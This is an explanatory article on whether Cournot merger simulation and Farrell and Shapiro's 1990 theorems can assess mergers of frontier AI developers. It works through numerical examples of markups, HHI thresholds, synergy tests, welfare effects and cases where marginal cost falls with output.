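# Can Cournot merger simulation assess acquisitions of frontier AI developers?

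## What is merger simulation, and how does the Cournot model work?

Economists use merger simulation to predict how a merger will change prices. They build a mathematical model of a market, set its parameters so that it reproduces today's prices and sales, then solve it again with two of the firms under one owner. Economists have published simulations of mergers in beer, bread, airlines, hospitals and many other industries. One of the oldest models they can use comes from the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who worked out in 1838 how two owners of mineral springs would share a market. In his model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the total quantity determines a single market price.

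Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models with capabilities at or near the best available. Whether Cournot's model can assess a merger between two of them depends on how each firm's marginal cost changes with output and how it reacts when rivals expand. The best-known theorems about mergers in the model, which the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro proved in 1990, require a condition on each of these.

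The legal question in U.S. merger review is whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. Authorities usually begin with market shares, which they combine into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. For example, four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% have an HHI of 2,600 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024). A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, authorities presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either the resulting HHI is above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. The merging companies can rebut this presumption.

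The count is quick, but it does not include prices. It also assumes that the merged firm will keep the two firms' combined share, which it may not want to do. A simulation predicts the percentage change in price, and it can weigh a cost saving against the loss of a competitor in the same calculation. Leonard and Zona point out in *Simulation in Competitive Analysis* that the size of the predicted change matters in practice, because spending heavily to stop mergers that would barely move prices is arguably poor policy.

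### What an AI developer pays for

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs many specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and pays for this before selling access to the model. The training cost is the same however many people use the model.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Developers usually sell it by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a typical word. Each answer uses chips and electricity, so inference needs more computing capacity as customers use it more.

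A compute contract is a long-term agreement to buy or lease that capacity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described several such contracts in the papers it filed for its public share offering in October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company must make some of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws on the same filing to contrast this with the position of Anthropic's customers, who have no matching obligation and can leave at any time. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers.

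Economists classify costs by how they change with output. A fixed cost does not change with the quantity sold. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units, and it can fall a lot while marginal cost stays the same. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on training a model and then $2 on every million tokens it serves. If it sells 100 trillion tokens, training costs $6 per million tokens and average cost is $8. Average cost falls to $4 at 300 trillion tokens and $3 at 600 trillion, while the marginal cost of another million tokens stays at $2.

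Anthropic's accounts show how easily a fall in cost per dollar of sales can be mistaken for a fall in marginal cost. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later, Zinner reports, those costs had dropped to 55% of revenue. The company says this happened because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. The drop would look much the same whether the marginal cost of a token had fallen, risen or stayed constant.

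Training is a fixed cost, so it does not affect the extra revenue or extra cost that a firm compares when deciding whether to sell a little more. Leonard and Zona note that simulations therefore normally ignore savings in fixed cost, which may explain why two companies want to merge but do not normally change the price. But fixed cost limits how low prices can go in the long run. A firm that charged no more than a flat marginal cost would never recover what it spent on training, so a price above marginal cost is not in itself a sign of weak competition.

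### Two firms choosing quantities

Take two invented developers, A and B, whose models are interchangeable. Each has a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens. Let Q be the total number of tokens they sell in a day, in trillions, and let the price in dollars per million tokens be

P = 14 − Q.

Every extra trillion tokens a day pushes the price down by a dollar. A's daily profit, in millions of dollars and before fixed costs, is its markup times its quantity: (14 − qA − qB − 2) × qA. For any given output by B, the most profitable choice for A is

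qA = 6 − qB/2.

This is A's reaction curve, and it slopes down. If B sells nothing, A sells 6. If B sells 2, A cuts its sales to 5, because B's sales lower the price and each further sale earns A less. B's reaction curve is the same with the roles reversed.

The market is in equilibrium when each firm's quantity is the best reply to the other's. Here that happens when both sell 4, for a total of 8 and a price of $6, and each earns $16 million a day. If A sold 5 while B still sold 4, the price would fall to $5, and if A sold 3, the price would rise to $7. Either way A would earn only $15 million, so it has no reason to change its quantity, and the same is true of B. The firms reach the same point if they start somewhere else. If A sells 6, B's best reply is 3, A's best reply to that is 4.5, B's is then 3.75, and the two quantities close in on 4.

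A single owner of both firms would sell 6 and charge $8. If price competition eliminated the markup, the price would fall to the marginal cost of $2. The Cournot price lies between the two and moves toward marginal cost as the number of firms grows.

### From market share to markup

The model also contains a rule that links a firm's market share to its markup, the gap between price and marginal cost. Let b be the amount by which one more unit of output lowers the price. A firm that sells q units and adds another one receives P for it, but loses b on each of the q units it was selling already. It stops expanding when what remains just covers marginal cost, MC:

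P − bq = MC, or P − MC = bq.

Dividing both sides by P, and multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by total quantity Q, gives

(P − MC)/P = (q/Q) × (bQ/P).

The first term on the right is the firm's market share, and the second is one divided by the demand elasticity, the percentage fall in quantity demanded when price rises by one percent. So a firm's markup, as a share of price, equals its market share divided by the demand elasticity. In the example, the elasticity at equilibrium is 6/8, or 0.75, and each firm has half the market. Dividing 0.5 by 0.75 gives two thirds, which equals the $4 markup divided by the $6 price.

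If B's marginal cost rises to $5, equilibrium output shifts to 5 for A and 2 for B, at a price of $7. A now has 71% of the market and a markup of 71% of the price, and B has 29% of each. The two percentages match because the elasticity is exactly 1 here. A has the larger share and markup because its marginal cost is lower. In their survey *Antitrust* (2007), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow and Shapiro, of the 1990 theorems, stress that a large share and a large markup of this kind need not mean inefficiency.

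Kaplow and Shapiro also derive the formula that gave the HHI its standing in economics. The average markup across firms, weighted by market share, equals the HHI (with shares as fractions instead of percentages) divided by the demand elasticity. For a given elasticity, more concentrated markets therefore have higher average markups. But the formula describes only one equilibrium at a time. To find a merger's effect on price, they explain, one has to specify how combining the two firms changes their costs, then compare the equilibria before and after the merger.

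### Simulating a merger

With constant marginal costs, the whole procedure takes four steps.

1. Observe the price, each firm's market share and the demand elasticity, and choose a shape for the demand curve.
2. Use the markup rule backwards to infer each firm's marginal cost.
3. Replace the two merging firms with one, and give it a marginal cost that includes any expected saving.
4. Solve for the new equilibrium and compare prices.

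A University of Toronto teaching spreadsheet, *Merger simulation with linear Cournot model*, models a merger between firms 1 and 2 in a four-firm market with demand P = 500 − 0.5Q. The merged firm produces everything at a marginal cost of 97, which is firm 1's marginal cost of 100 less a 3% saving.

| | Marginal cost | Output before | Share before | Output after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
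| Firm 1 | 100 | 188 | 30.7% | | |
| Firm 2 | 125 | 138 | 22.5% | | |
| Firms 1 and 2 merged | 97 | | | 227 | 39.2% |
| Firm 3 | 150 | 88 | 14.4% | 121 | 20.9% |
| Firm 4 | 95 | 198 | 32.4% | 231 | 39.9% |
| Whole market | | 612 | 100% | 579 | 100% |
| Price | | 194 | | 210.5 | |

The marginal costs are inputs to the spreadsheet, but an authority that could not observe them could calculate them. At a price of 194 and a quantity of 612, the elasticity of demand is 0.634. Firm 1's markup must therefore be its market share, 0.307, divided by 0.634, or about 48% of the price, which leaves a marginal cost of 100.

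The merger raises the price from 194 to 210.5, or 8.5%. Firms 1 and 2 sold a total of 326 units before the deal and sell 227 after it, because when one of them cuts output, both halves of the merged business now benefit from the higher price. Firms 3 and 4 respond to the higher price by selling 33 more units each, which replaces two thirds of the cut. Buyers lose 9,826 and the firms together gain 9,098, for a net loss of 728.

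The HHI before the merger is 30.7² + 22.5² + 14.4² + 32.4², or 2,706. After the merger, using the new shares, it is 3,566. An authority following the guidelines would get a different figure because it would add the merging firms' old shares, giving the merged firm 53% of the market. Under that method, the HHI rises by twice the product of the two shares, roughly 1,400 points, to about 4,100. The deal is far over the threshold under both methods.

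Without the 3% saving, the price would have risen to 211.25, so the saving lowers it by only 0.75. The merged firm's marginal cost would have to fall to 31 to keep the price at 194. Only the fall in marginal cost from 100 to 97 counts as a synergy, which economists define as a saving that the firms could not get by reallocating output between their existing facilities. Moving firm 2's production to firm 1's cheaper facilities is such a reallocation, so it does not count.

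The merger also reduces the combined profit of firms 1 and 2, from 27,194 to 25,764.5. Their rivals get most of the benefit of the higher price, and firm 3's profit nearly doubles. Kaplow and Shapiro trace the problem to a 1983 article by Salant, Switzer and Reynolds. If all firms have the same constant marginal cost, a merger amounts to closing the acquired firm, and in that article's example it is unprofitable unless the merging firms make up at least 80% of the industry. Real firms presumably merge because they have assets worth combining or fixed costs to save. A fixed-cost saving of 1,430 would make the Toronto merger profitable, and the price would still be 210.5.

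The 8.5% prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the demand curve is a straight line. Suppose instead that the elasticity stays at 0.634 at every price. The starting price, shares and marginal costs are unchanged, and an authority could not tell the two cases apart from anything it could observe on the day of the merger. But the predicted price now rises by 24%, to about 240. In an example from Leonard and Zona, in which two firms set prices instead of quantities, the predicted increase is 8% with straight-line demand and 50% with constant elasticity. An authority can use price and sales records over a long period to help decide which shape fits, but it can estimate the slope of demand more precisely than the curvature.

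Costs raise a similar difficulty. The markup rule gives firm 1's marginal cost at the 188 units it was selling, but the merged firm sells 227. The Toronto example assumes that marginal cost is the same at every output. Leonard and Zona warn that if marginal cost varies with output, the authority cannot infer the whole cost curve from the observed price and quantities and has to estimate it from cost records. It may be able to get those records from the merging companies but is much less likely to get them from their rivals, which is one reason economists seldom run simulations of this type.

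## What did Farrell and Shapiro prove, and under which conditions?

Farrell and Shapiro (1990), in *Horizontal Mergers*, looked for results in Cournot's model that hold across a wide range of demand and cost curves. An authority can therefore reach some conclusions without rivals' cost records or estimates of whole curves. Farrell and Shapiro derived a test for whether a merger lowers the price and proved that a merger without synergies always raises it. They also worked out when a profitable merger raises total welfare, meaning the combined gains of buyers and firms, even though buyers pay more. These results require two conditions on the slopes of the curves.

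### The two conditions

Let P′ be the change in price when total output rises by one unit. It is negative. P″ is the change in P′ itself, which is zero if the demand curve is a straight line. For firm i, qᵢ is its output and cᵢ″ is the change in its marginal cost when it produces one more unit. Georgiadis, in *Module 5*, a set of lecture notes on the article, gives the conditions in a form equivalent to this:

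First condition: P′ + qᵢP″ < 0

Second condition: cᵢ″ > P′

The first condition is that a firm's marginal revenue falls when its rivals sell more. Marginal revenue is what the firm gains by selling one more unit, after allowing for the lower price on the rest. Each extra unit rivals sell changes the price by P′, which is negative, and may also change the slope of demand, which matters on all qᵢ of the firm's units. The condition always holds when demand is a straight line, but it can fail for a large firm if the demand curve flattens quickly as output grows. If demand has a constant elasticity e, the condition holds only for firms with a market share below e/(1 + e). In the constant-elasticity version of the Toronto merger, e is 0.634, so the limit is 38.8%. The two largest firms each have about 38% after the merger, just under the limit.

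Both sides of the second condition can be negative. In the market shared by developers A and B, each extra trillion tokens a day lowers the price by $1, so P′ is −1. The condition therefore allows a developer's marginal cost to rise with output, stay flat, or fall by less than $1 with each extra trillion. A fall of 30 cents satisfies it, but a fall of $1.20 violates it, and the predictions below can then reverse.

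Together the conditions pin down how a firm responds to its rivals. At its best output, marginal revenue equals marginal cost:

P + qᵢP′ − cᵢ′ = 0.

Suppose rivals add one unit and the firm changes its own output by R. The rivals' unit changes the left-hand side by P′ + qᵢP″. Each unit that the firm adds itself changes it by 2P′ + qᵢP″ − cᵢ″. The two changes must cancel out, so

R = −(P′ + qᵢP″) / [(P′ + qᵢP″) + (P′ − cᵢ″)].

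The first condition makes P′ + qᵢP″ negative, and the second makes P′ − cᵢ″ negative. The fraction is then a negative number divided by a more negative one, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the minus sign in front puts R between −1 and 0. For A and B, with flat marginal cost, R is −1/2, the slope of the reaction curve found earlier. If their marginal cost instead fell by 50 cents with each extra trillion tokens, R would be −2/3.

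So a firm cuts back when its rivals expand, but by less than they expanded. If the merged firm wants to sell more than its two halves sold before, its rivals will offset only part of the increase, and the price must fall. If it wants to sell less, the price must rise.

### When does a merger lower the price?

Hold the rivals' output fixed and ask whether the merged firm would go beyond the old joint output. As before, let b be the amount by which one more unit lowers the price. Each firm's markup before the merger was b times its own output, so the two markups added up to b(q₁ + q₂). If the merged firm sells q₁ + q₂ units and adds another, it earns the price minus its marginal cost on that unit and loses b on each of the others. The loss is exactly the sum of the old markups. The merged firm therefore expands, and the price falls, only if

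P − MCₘ > (P − MC₁) + (P − MC₂).

Here P is the pre-merger price and MCₘ is the merged firm's marginal cost at the merging firms' combined pre-merger output. If the two sides are equal, the merger doesn't change the price.

Suppose the price is 10 and the two firms have marginal costs of 6 and 7. Their markups are 4 and 3, so the merged firm needs a markup above 7, which means a marginal cost below 3, half that of the more efficient partner. In general, the merged firm's marginal cost must be lower than the more efficient partner's by more than the other partner's markup. In the Toronto example, firm 1's marginal cost was 100 and firm 2's markup was 69. The difference is 31, which matches the simulation.

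Every term in the test is evaluated at the pre-merger price and outputs, so an authority can apply it without knowing the shape of the demand curve at higher prices. This is an advantage over simulation, where that shape moved the predicted increase from 8.5% to 24%. But the test gives only the direction of the price change. Reisinger and Zenger show in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that, with constant marginal costs, the size of the increase depends on the smaller partner's market share and the number of firms, not on how the other firms divide the rest of the market. If demand is a straight line and the merger saves no costs, the price rises by the smaller partner's pre-merger markup divided by the pre-merger number of firms. In Toronto, the price rises by 69/4, or 17.25, to the 211.25 reported above.

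The test is very hard for large firms to pass. By the markup rule, the required saving in marginal cost, as a fraction of the price, equals the smaller merging firm's market share divided by the demand elasticity. In *Scale Economies and Synergies in Horizontal Merger Analysis*, Farrell and Shapiro (2000) consider two firms that each have 20% of a market with a demand elasticity of 1. Marginal cost would have to fall from 80% of the price to 60%, a cut of a quarter. They calculate that this would require economies of scale so strong that doubling all inputs yields at least 2.4 times the output.

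For some mergers, no cost saving is large enough to lower the price. A and B each have a markup of $4 at a price of $6, so the merged firm would need a markup above $8 at that price, which is impossible because marginal cost can't be negative. Even with a marginal cost of zero, the merged firm would raise the price to $7 and sell 7 trillion tokens a day. The same limit applies to any merger in which the firms' joint market share is larger than the demand elasticity.

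Any merger that passes the test is also profitable, at least when marginal costs are constant. Nocke and Whinston (2008), in *Dynamic Merger Review*, explain that if the price stays the same, the merged firm sells the same quantity at a larger markup, and an even lower marginal cost adds to its profit. They also consider several mergers proposed over time. If each firm belongs to at most one possible merger, and firms can propose a rejected merger again later, an authority that cares about buyers can judge each merger against the current market. A merger that lowers the price still does not harm buyers after another price-lowering merger has gone through.

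### Savings that cannot lower the price

Fixed-cost savings do not affect the test. Two developers that merge and train one model instead of two might save hundreds of millions of dollars, but if serving another token costs the same as before, the merged firm's markup at the old price is less than the sum of the two firms' positive markups, so the price rises.

A merger without synergies, in which the owner can only move output between the two existing operations, also fails the test. If marginal cost rises with output at both, the owner moves production from the operation with the higher marginal cost to the other until their marginal costs are equal. The merged firm's marginal cost then lies between the two old ones, as Georgiadis shows, but the test requires it to be well below both.

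That proof does not cover firms whose marginal cost falls with output, because concentrating production in one place can then push marginal cost below both old levels. The result still holds if both conditions do. If the merged firm produced at least as much as the two firms did before, at least one of its operations, say the first, would produce at least its old amount. Before the merger, that operation expanded until an extra unit just covered its cost. Under the first condition, an extra unit brings in less revenue when total output is larger. Under the second, the operation's marginal revenue falls faster than its marginal cost as its own output grows. So an extra unit there can now at best break even by itself. If the other operation is still running, the extra unit also reduces revenue there, and if it has closed, the first has expanded so far that its last unit loses money by itself.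 Either way, the merged firm does better by producing less.

For example, suppose A and B each have a marginal cost of 6 − 0.5q, which falls by 50 cents with each extra trillion tokens, and demand is still P = 14 − Q. Before the merger, each sells 3.2 trillion tokens, the price is $7.60 and marginal cost is $4.40. A single owner would serve everyone from one operation and sell 5.33 trillion tokens. Marginal cost would fall by 24%, to $3.33, but the price would rise by 14%, to $8.67.

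Farrell and Shapiro call this the No-Synergies Theorem and explain it intuitively. If a firm could have cut its unit costs by growing but did not, presumably the extra output would have lowered the price too much. After the merger, the same drop in price would also reduce revenue from the partner's sales, so the firm has even less reason to expand.

For the same reason they do not count ordinary economies of scale as synergies: either firm could have reached the larger scale alone. Discounts for buying in volume fall into this group too, which would include a better price on a larger order of chips. Their examples of real synergies involve assets that are hard to buy or copy. BP and ARCO had run the Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska together for more than twenty years, with persistent disputes over how to manage it, and a single owner might extract the oil more cheaply. (Shapiro worked for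 the two companies on that merger.)

The theorem depends on the firms behaving as Cournot assumed. Farrell and Shapiro describe two colluding firms that split a market equally and charge the monopoly price, each producing in a plant that is too small. If the firms merge and close one plant, marginal cost may fall, and the new monopoly price will then be lower than the old collusive one. Farrell and Shapiro suspect, but have not proved, that a merger without synergies can lower the price only if competition was already weaker than in Cournot's model. Companies would have trouble using this in their defence, because they would have to argue that they had been colluding. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, derive separate conditions for a merger to benefit buyers when firms compete on price with differentiated products.

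### The effect on buyers and rivals

A merger that raises the price can still raise total welfare. Measuring the change in welfare directly would require knowing the merged firm's new costs, which outsiders can hardly check. Farrell and Shapiro instead assume that the merger is profitable, since the firms chose to merge, and add up its effects on buyers and non-merging firms. They call this sum the external effect. If the merging firms gain and the external effect is positive, total welfare must rise.

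Suppose the merged firm cuts its output a little, and total output ends up one small unit lower after rivals have responded. The price rises by b, so buyers pay b more on every unit sold in the market. On units sold by non-merging firms, the extra payment is a transfer from buyers to those firms and cancels out. This leaves a loss of b on each of the merging firms' units, or b × qᵢₙ in total, where qᵢₙ is their joint output.

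The non-merging firms also expand. Let λᵢ be the number of units that firm i adds for each unit by which total output falls. It earns its markup on them, and that markup is bqᵢ. The external effect is therefore

b × (sum of λᵢqᵢ over the non-merging firms − qᵢₙ).

Dividing the outputs by total quantity gives a test in market shares. The external effect of a small cut is positive if the merging firms' joint share is less than the sum of the other firms' shares, each multiplied by that firm's λ.

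With linear demand and constant marginal costs, every λ is 1. Each firm's reaction curve has a slope of −1/2, so a firm adds one unit when the others cut two, and total output falls by one. The merger then passes if the merging firms' combined market share is below 50%.

The 50% figure is not a general rule. Georgiadis also considers a case with linear demand where each firm's marginal cost rises in proportion to its output. There λᵢ equals the firm's market share divided by the demand elasticity, so the test compares the merging firms' combined share with the sum of the other firms' squared shares divided by the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, the merging firms have 40% of the market, and two other firms have 30% each, the merger fails because 40% far exceeds 0.09 + 0.09, or 18%. With six other firms at 10% each, the sum is only 6%. Firms that can expand only at rising cost add little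 output, and small firms have small markups, so the output they add is worth less.

McAfee and Williams (1992), in *Horizontal Mergers and Antitrust Policy*, found the same pattern in a related model where merging firms pool their capital. Mergers are more likely to raise total welfare when the non-merging firms are concentrated. Mergers that create a new largest firm, or enlarge the existing one, reduce total welfare.

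Farrell and Shapiro argue that the HHI can mislead when every increase in concentration is taken as a warning sign. In a Cournot equilibrium, a small change in the firms' outputs raises total welfare if the percentage change in total output plus half the percentage change in the HHI is positive. So if total output stays the same and the HHI rises, welfare rises too. This is because low marginal costs are what make firms large in this model, so shifting production to larger firms lowers the total cost of production. For example, moving a unit of production from a firm with a marginal cost of $5 to one with a marginal cost of $2 saves $3.

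### From a small change to a whole merger

The share test applies to a small cut in output, but a real merger can take a large amount of output off the market. Its whole effect is the sum of the effects of many small cuts, which we can calculate for the Toronto example. Firms 1 and 2 together start with 326 units and firms 3 and 4 with 286, and each unit off the market raises the price by 0.5. The first unit therefore has an external effect of 0.5 × (286 − 326), or −20. By the end, firms 1 and 2 are down to 227 units and the others are up to 352, so the last unit has an effect of +62.5. The average is 21.25, and total output falls by 33 units, for an external effect of about +701. Comparing the two equilibria gives the same number, since buyers lose 9,826 and firms 3 and 4 gain 10,527.

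The external effect improved along the way because the merging firms shrank while the others grew. Farrell and Shapiro's Proposition 5 gives conditions under which this always happens. If the merging firms pass the share test at the start, and the merger is profitable and raises the price, then under these conditions the whole merger raises total welfare. Brito (2007), in *The Farrell and Shapiro condition revisited*, lists them:

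- P″ and P‴ (the change in P″ as output grows) must not be negative. Straight-line demand qualifies, but constant-elasticity demand does not, because its P‴ is negative.
- For every non-merging firm, cᵢ″ must not be negative. Its marginal cost may stay flat or rise with output, but it may not fall.
- For every non-merging firm, cᵢ‴ must not be positive, so marginal cost may not rise at an increasing rate.

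The requirement on cᵢ″ is stricter than the second condition. If a rival developer's marginal cost drops by 30 cents per extra trillion tokens and the market price drops by $1, the second condition holds, the reaction slope stays between −1 and 0, and the price test still works. But Proposition 5 does not apply, so an authority could not use the share test to conclude that the whole merger raises welfare.

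The conclusion might still be true. If demand is linear and the rivals' marginal costs fall linearly, each λ is constant, and the step from a small cut to the whole merger is valid. With other shapes, the authority would have to add up the small effects itself, which requires the rivals' cost curves that the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

The Toronto merger shows two further limits. First, failing the share test does not prove harm. The merging firms had 53% of the market, above the 50% limit, but the merger's external effect was positive. Second, Proposition 5 covers only mergers that are profitable for the merging firms. In this case they lost 1,430, so total welfare fell by 728 despite the positive external effect.

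### Why would the firms merge?

That restriction matters because most mergers in the basic Cournot model reduce the merging firms' combined profit. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) presented this as one of several bizarre results of treating a merger simply as a change in who owns the firms.

If three identical developers face P = 14 − Q and a marginal cost of $2, the price is $5, and each sells 3 trillion tokens a day and earns $9 million a day before fixed costs. If two of them merge without any cost savings, the market becomes the duopoly of A and B, in which the price is $6 and each firm earns $16 million. The merging pair earned $18 million before, so it loses $2 million, while the third developer gains $7 million without taking part in the merger. With five developers earning $4 million each, four would have to merge just to break even, which is where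 the 80% figure comes from.

The merged firm cuts its output from 6 because a single owner's best reply to the third developer's 3 is 4.5. As it cuts back, its rival expands, and they settle at 4 each. If the merged firm could commit to selling 6, the third developer would stay at 3 and nobody would lose. The merged firm would be better off that way, but Cournot's model gives it no way to commit.

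For merger review, this can be read in two ways. The model may leave out whatever makes real mergers profitable, in which case its other predictions are also somewhat suspect. Or, in line with Farrell and Shapiro's approach, firms that still want to merge probably expect real savings. Farrell and Shapiro's 1990 article did not settle whether any merger meets all the requirements at once. Boccard (2009), in *On Efficiency, Concentration and Welfare*, points out this gap and calculates how different the firms' costs must be for a merger to be profitable and also increase total welfare.

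Such mergers exist. With the same demand curve and three developers whose marginal costs are $3, $5 and $1, the price is $5.75 and the first two developers have 42% of the market between them. If those two merge and close the $5 operation, the price rises to $6 and the merged firm earns $0.88 million a day more than the two did separately. The third developer gains $2.44 million a day and buyers lose $2.03 million. Total welfare rises by about $1.3 million a day without any synergy, mostly because the lowest-cost producer now serves more of the market.

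### Werden's criticism

Gregory Werden, an economist at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, objected to the 1990 article's policy argument in a comment he circulated as *Antitrust Policy Toward Horizontal Mergers* (1990) and published the following year. He accused Farrell and Shapiro of proposing, with hardly any qualification, to replace existing enforcement policy with an analysis of external effects.

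Farrell and Shapiro replied in *Horizontal mergers* (1991), which later appeared in a collection under the title *Cournot and merger control* (1998). They attributed most of the criticism to a misunderstanding and still defended the policy. They argued that a market economy should keep government intervention to a minimum and that, apart from concerns about income distribution, the main reason to intervene is harm to third parties. Their approach would also spare regulators from judging a merger's internal savings from the outside, which they saw as a serious obstacle in merger control. They qualified their support by saying that such a policy would be desirable "if feasible".

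The disagreement is partly about whose gains should count. The external effect gives a dollar of profit for a rival the same weight as a dollar lost by a buyer. As Georgiadis describes U.S. law, the standard is a merger's effect on buyers, and the merger in the last example fails it because the price rises by 25 cents. For an authority bound by that standard, the price test in the 1990 article is useful, but Proposition 5 is mostly irrelevant. In a later summary, Hay and Werden mention only the price result, and not quite accurately. They write that Farrell and Shapiro showed that Cournot mergers always raise price, which is true only of mergers without sufficient synergies.

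The merging firms' profit is also unreliable evidence of a social gain, because it may come from someone whom the external effect leaves out. In Brito's analysis of suppliers, the share test still gives the right sign if suppliers are domestic and take the market price as given, and the merger changes only how much the industry buys. But if the merged firm uses its size to bargain for a lower price, part of its profit is the suppliers' loss. That loss occurs even if output never changes, so adding up small changes in output cannot capture it. A merger of two AI developers could look profitable for this reason alone, if the merged company negotiated cheaper compute contracts and used no less computing capacity than before.

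## What happens to the predictions when marginal cost falls with output?

Farrell and Shapiro's second condition allows marginal cost to fall with output, as long as it falls more slowly than the market price. In *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (2000), the economists Rabah Amir and Val Lambson found that some of the model's basic predictions reverse when a market crosses that line. They studied identical firms and asked how the price changes with the number of firms. The answer depends on the sign of

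−P′ + C″.

P′ is the slope of demand, and C″ is the slope of a firm's marginal cost. If the second condition, C″ > P′, holds at every output, adding firms lowers the price or leaves it unchanged. If C″ < P′ at every output, adding firms raises the price, so a merger can lower it without any synergy.

To see why this sum matters, suppose a firm's rivals sell one more unit and the firm cuts its own output by exactly one, so that total output and the price don't change. The firm now sells one unit fewer, so it would lose less revenue from the price drop if it expanded, and its marginal revenue is higher by −P′. But if marginal cost falls with output, its marginal cost is also higher, by −C″. If the first effect is larger, the firm adds some output back and total output rises. If the second is larger, the firm cuts its output by more than its rivals expanded, so total output falls and the firm's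 reaction curve is steeper than −1.

The total stays the same in this comparison, so the curvature of demand doesn't matter. Amir and Lambson's result therefore doesn't need the first condition.

### Three firms merge into two

Amir (2002), in *Market Structure, Scale Economies and Industry Performance*, extends the analysis to profits and welfare and illustrates it with straight-line demand and a quadratic cost curve. Let the price be P = 100 − Z, where Z is total output, and let each firm's cost of producing x units be

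C = 70x + dx².

Marginal cost is then 70 + 2dx. It is flat if d is 0, falls by 0.6 with each extra unit if d is −0.3, and falls by 1.2 if d is −0.6. Each extra unit lowers the price by 1, so the second condition holds if d is above −0.5. When n equal firms are all active, each sells

x = 30 / (n + 1 + 2d).

If two of three equal firms merge and marginal cost is flat or falling, the merged firm can minimize its cost by producing everything in one place. It then has the same cost curve as each partner had, so the merger creates no synergy and leaves two equal firms in the market.

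| | d = 0 | d = −0.3 | d = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before | 77.5 | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Price after | 80 | 75 | 66.7 |
| Average cost before | 70 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Average cost after | 70 | 66.3 | 60 |
| Change for buyers | −53.1 | −37.8 | +39.0 |
| Change for the merging firms | −12.5 | +0.4 | +19.3 |
| Change for the third firm | +43.8 | +54.9 | +65.2 |
| Change in total welfare | −21.9 | +17.4 | +123.4 |

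With flat marginal cost, the merger only removes a competitor, so total output falls by 2.5 units. Buyers valued those units, which cost 70 each to make, at an average of 78.75 each, so total welfare falls by 2.5 × 8.75, or 21.9.

At d = −0.3, the price still rises, but each remaining firm produces more, at a lower cost per unit. Output falls by about 1.5 units, each worth about 7 more than its average cost, for a loss of about 10. The other 25 units each cost 1.10 less to make, saving about 28. Buyers get none of this saving and are worse off by 37.8.

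The merging firms also gain slightly, whereas they lose when marginal cost is flat. Falling marginal cost is therefore one answer to the puzzle that Salant and his co-authors raised about unprofitable mergers. In this example, the merger raises total welfare if d is below about −0.20, but it is profitable only if d is below about −0.29. Between those values, the firms would need another reason to merge, such as a saving in fixed cost.

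When marginal cost falls with output, a simulation that assumes it is constant overstates the price increase and can predict an increase when the price falls. At d = −0.3, the markup rule correctly gives each firm's marginal cost before the merger as 64.7. If an authority held that figure constant, Reisinger and Zenger's formula would predict a price increase of 2.9, one third of the 8.8 markup. The actual increase is half that. At d = −0.6, the same method predicts an increase of 3.6, but the price falls by 1.2.

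Farrell and Shapiro's No-Synergies Theorem rules out such a price fall when both conditions hold. Before the merger, each firm sells 10.7 units at a markup of 10.7. If the merged firm kept selling the two firms' combined pre-merger output, its marginal cost would be 44.3 and its markup at the old price would be 23.6. This exceeds 21.4, the sum of the old markups, so the merger passes the price test.

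But the usual reasoning behind the test no longer works. The merged firm would sell more than 21.4 units if the third firm kept its output fixed, but in the new equilibrium it sells only 16.7. The price falls because the third firm expands its output by 6.0 units, which is more than the 4.8 units the merged firm cuts.

### Would the market reach that price?

Even so, the two firms are unlikely to settle at 16.7 units each. In this example, the slope of the reaction curve is −1/(2 + 2d), which is −0.5 at d = 0, −0.71 at d = −0.3 and −1.25 at d = −0.6. Suppose both firms are at the equilibrium for d = −0.6 and one of them sells an extra unit. The other cuts by 1.25, the first responds by adding 1.56, the other cuts by 1.95, and they keep moving further apart. At d = 0 and d = −0.3, each response is smaller than the one before, and the firms return to where they started.

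The same happens if firms move only gradually toward their best replies. Chuman proves in *Stability and Instability of the Cournot Equilibrium* that, with identical firms, the equilibrium in which all are active is then unstable whenever the second condition fails. It is stable when both of Farrell and Shapiro's conditions hold.

In the d = −0.6 merger, the merged firm starts with its partners' joint output of 21.4 units and the third firm with 10.7. The merged firm's best reply to 10.7 is 24.1. The third firm then cuts to 7.4, the merged firm expands to 28.3, the third firm cuts to 2.1, and the merged firm expands to 34.8. Even if the third firm produced nothing, the price would now be 65.2, which is less than the 70 its first unit costs to make, so it stops selling. The merged firm then moves to the monopoly output of 37.5 and charges 62.5.

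Monopoly is also an equilibrium. An entrant producing x would have an average cost of 70 − 0.6x and would push the price down to 62.5 − x, so it would lose money at any output. The monopolist's average cost is 47.5 because it produces much more. Its price is lower than the price with two or three active firms, and total welfare is higher.

Amir notes that any number of the firms can be active while the others produce nothing. The market with three firms therefore has seven equilibria at d = −0.6: one with all three firms active, three with two active and three with one active. After the merger, it has three equilibria. The price could be 67.9 (three active firms), 66.7 (two) or 62.5 (one) before the merger, and 66.7 or 62.5 afterwards. A program that solves the usual equations for two active firms gives 66.7, without indicating that other solutions exist or that this one is unstable.

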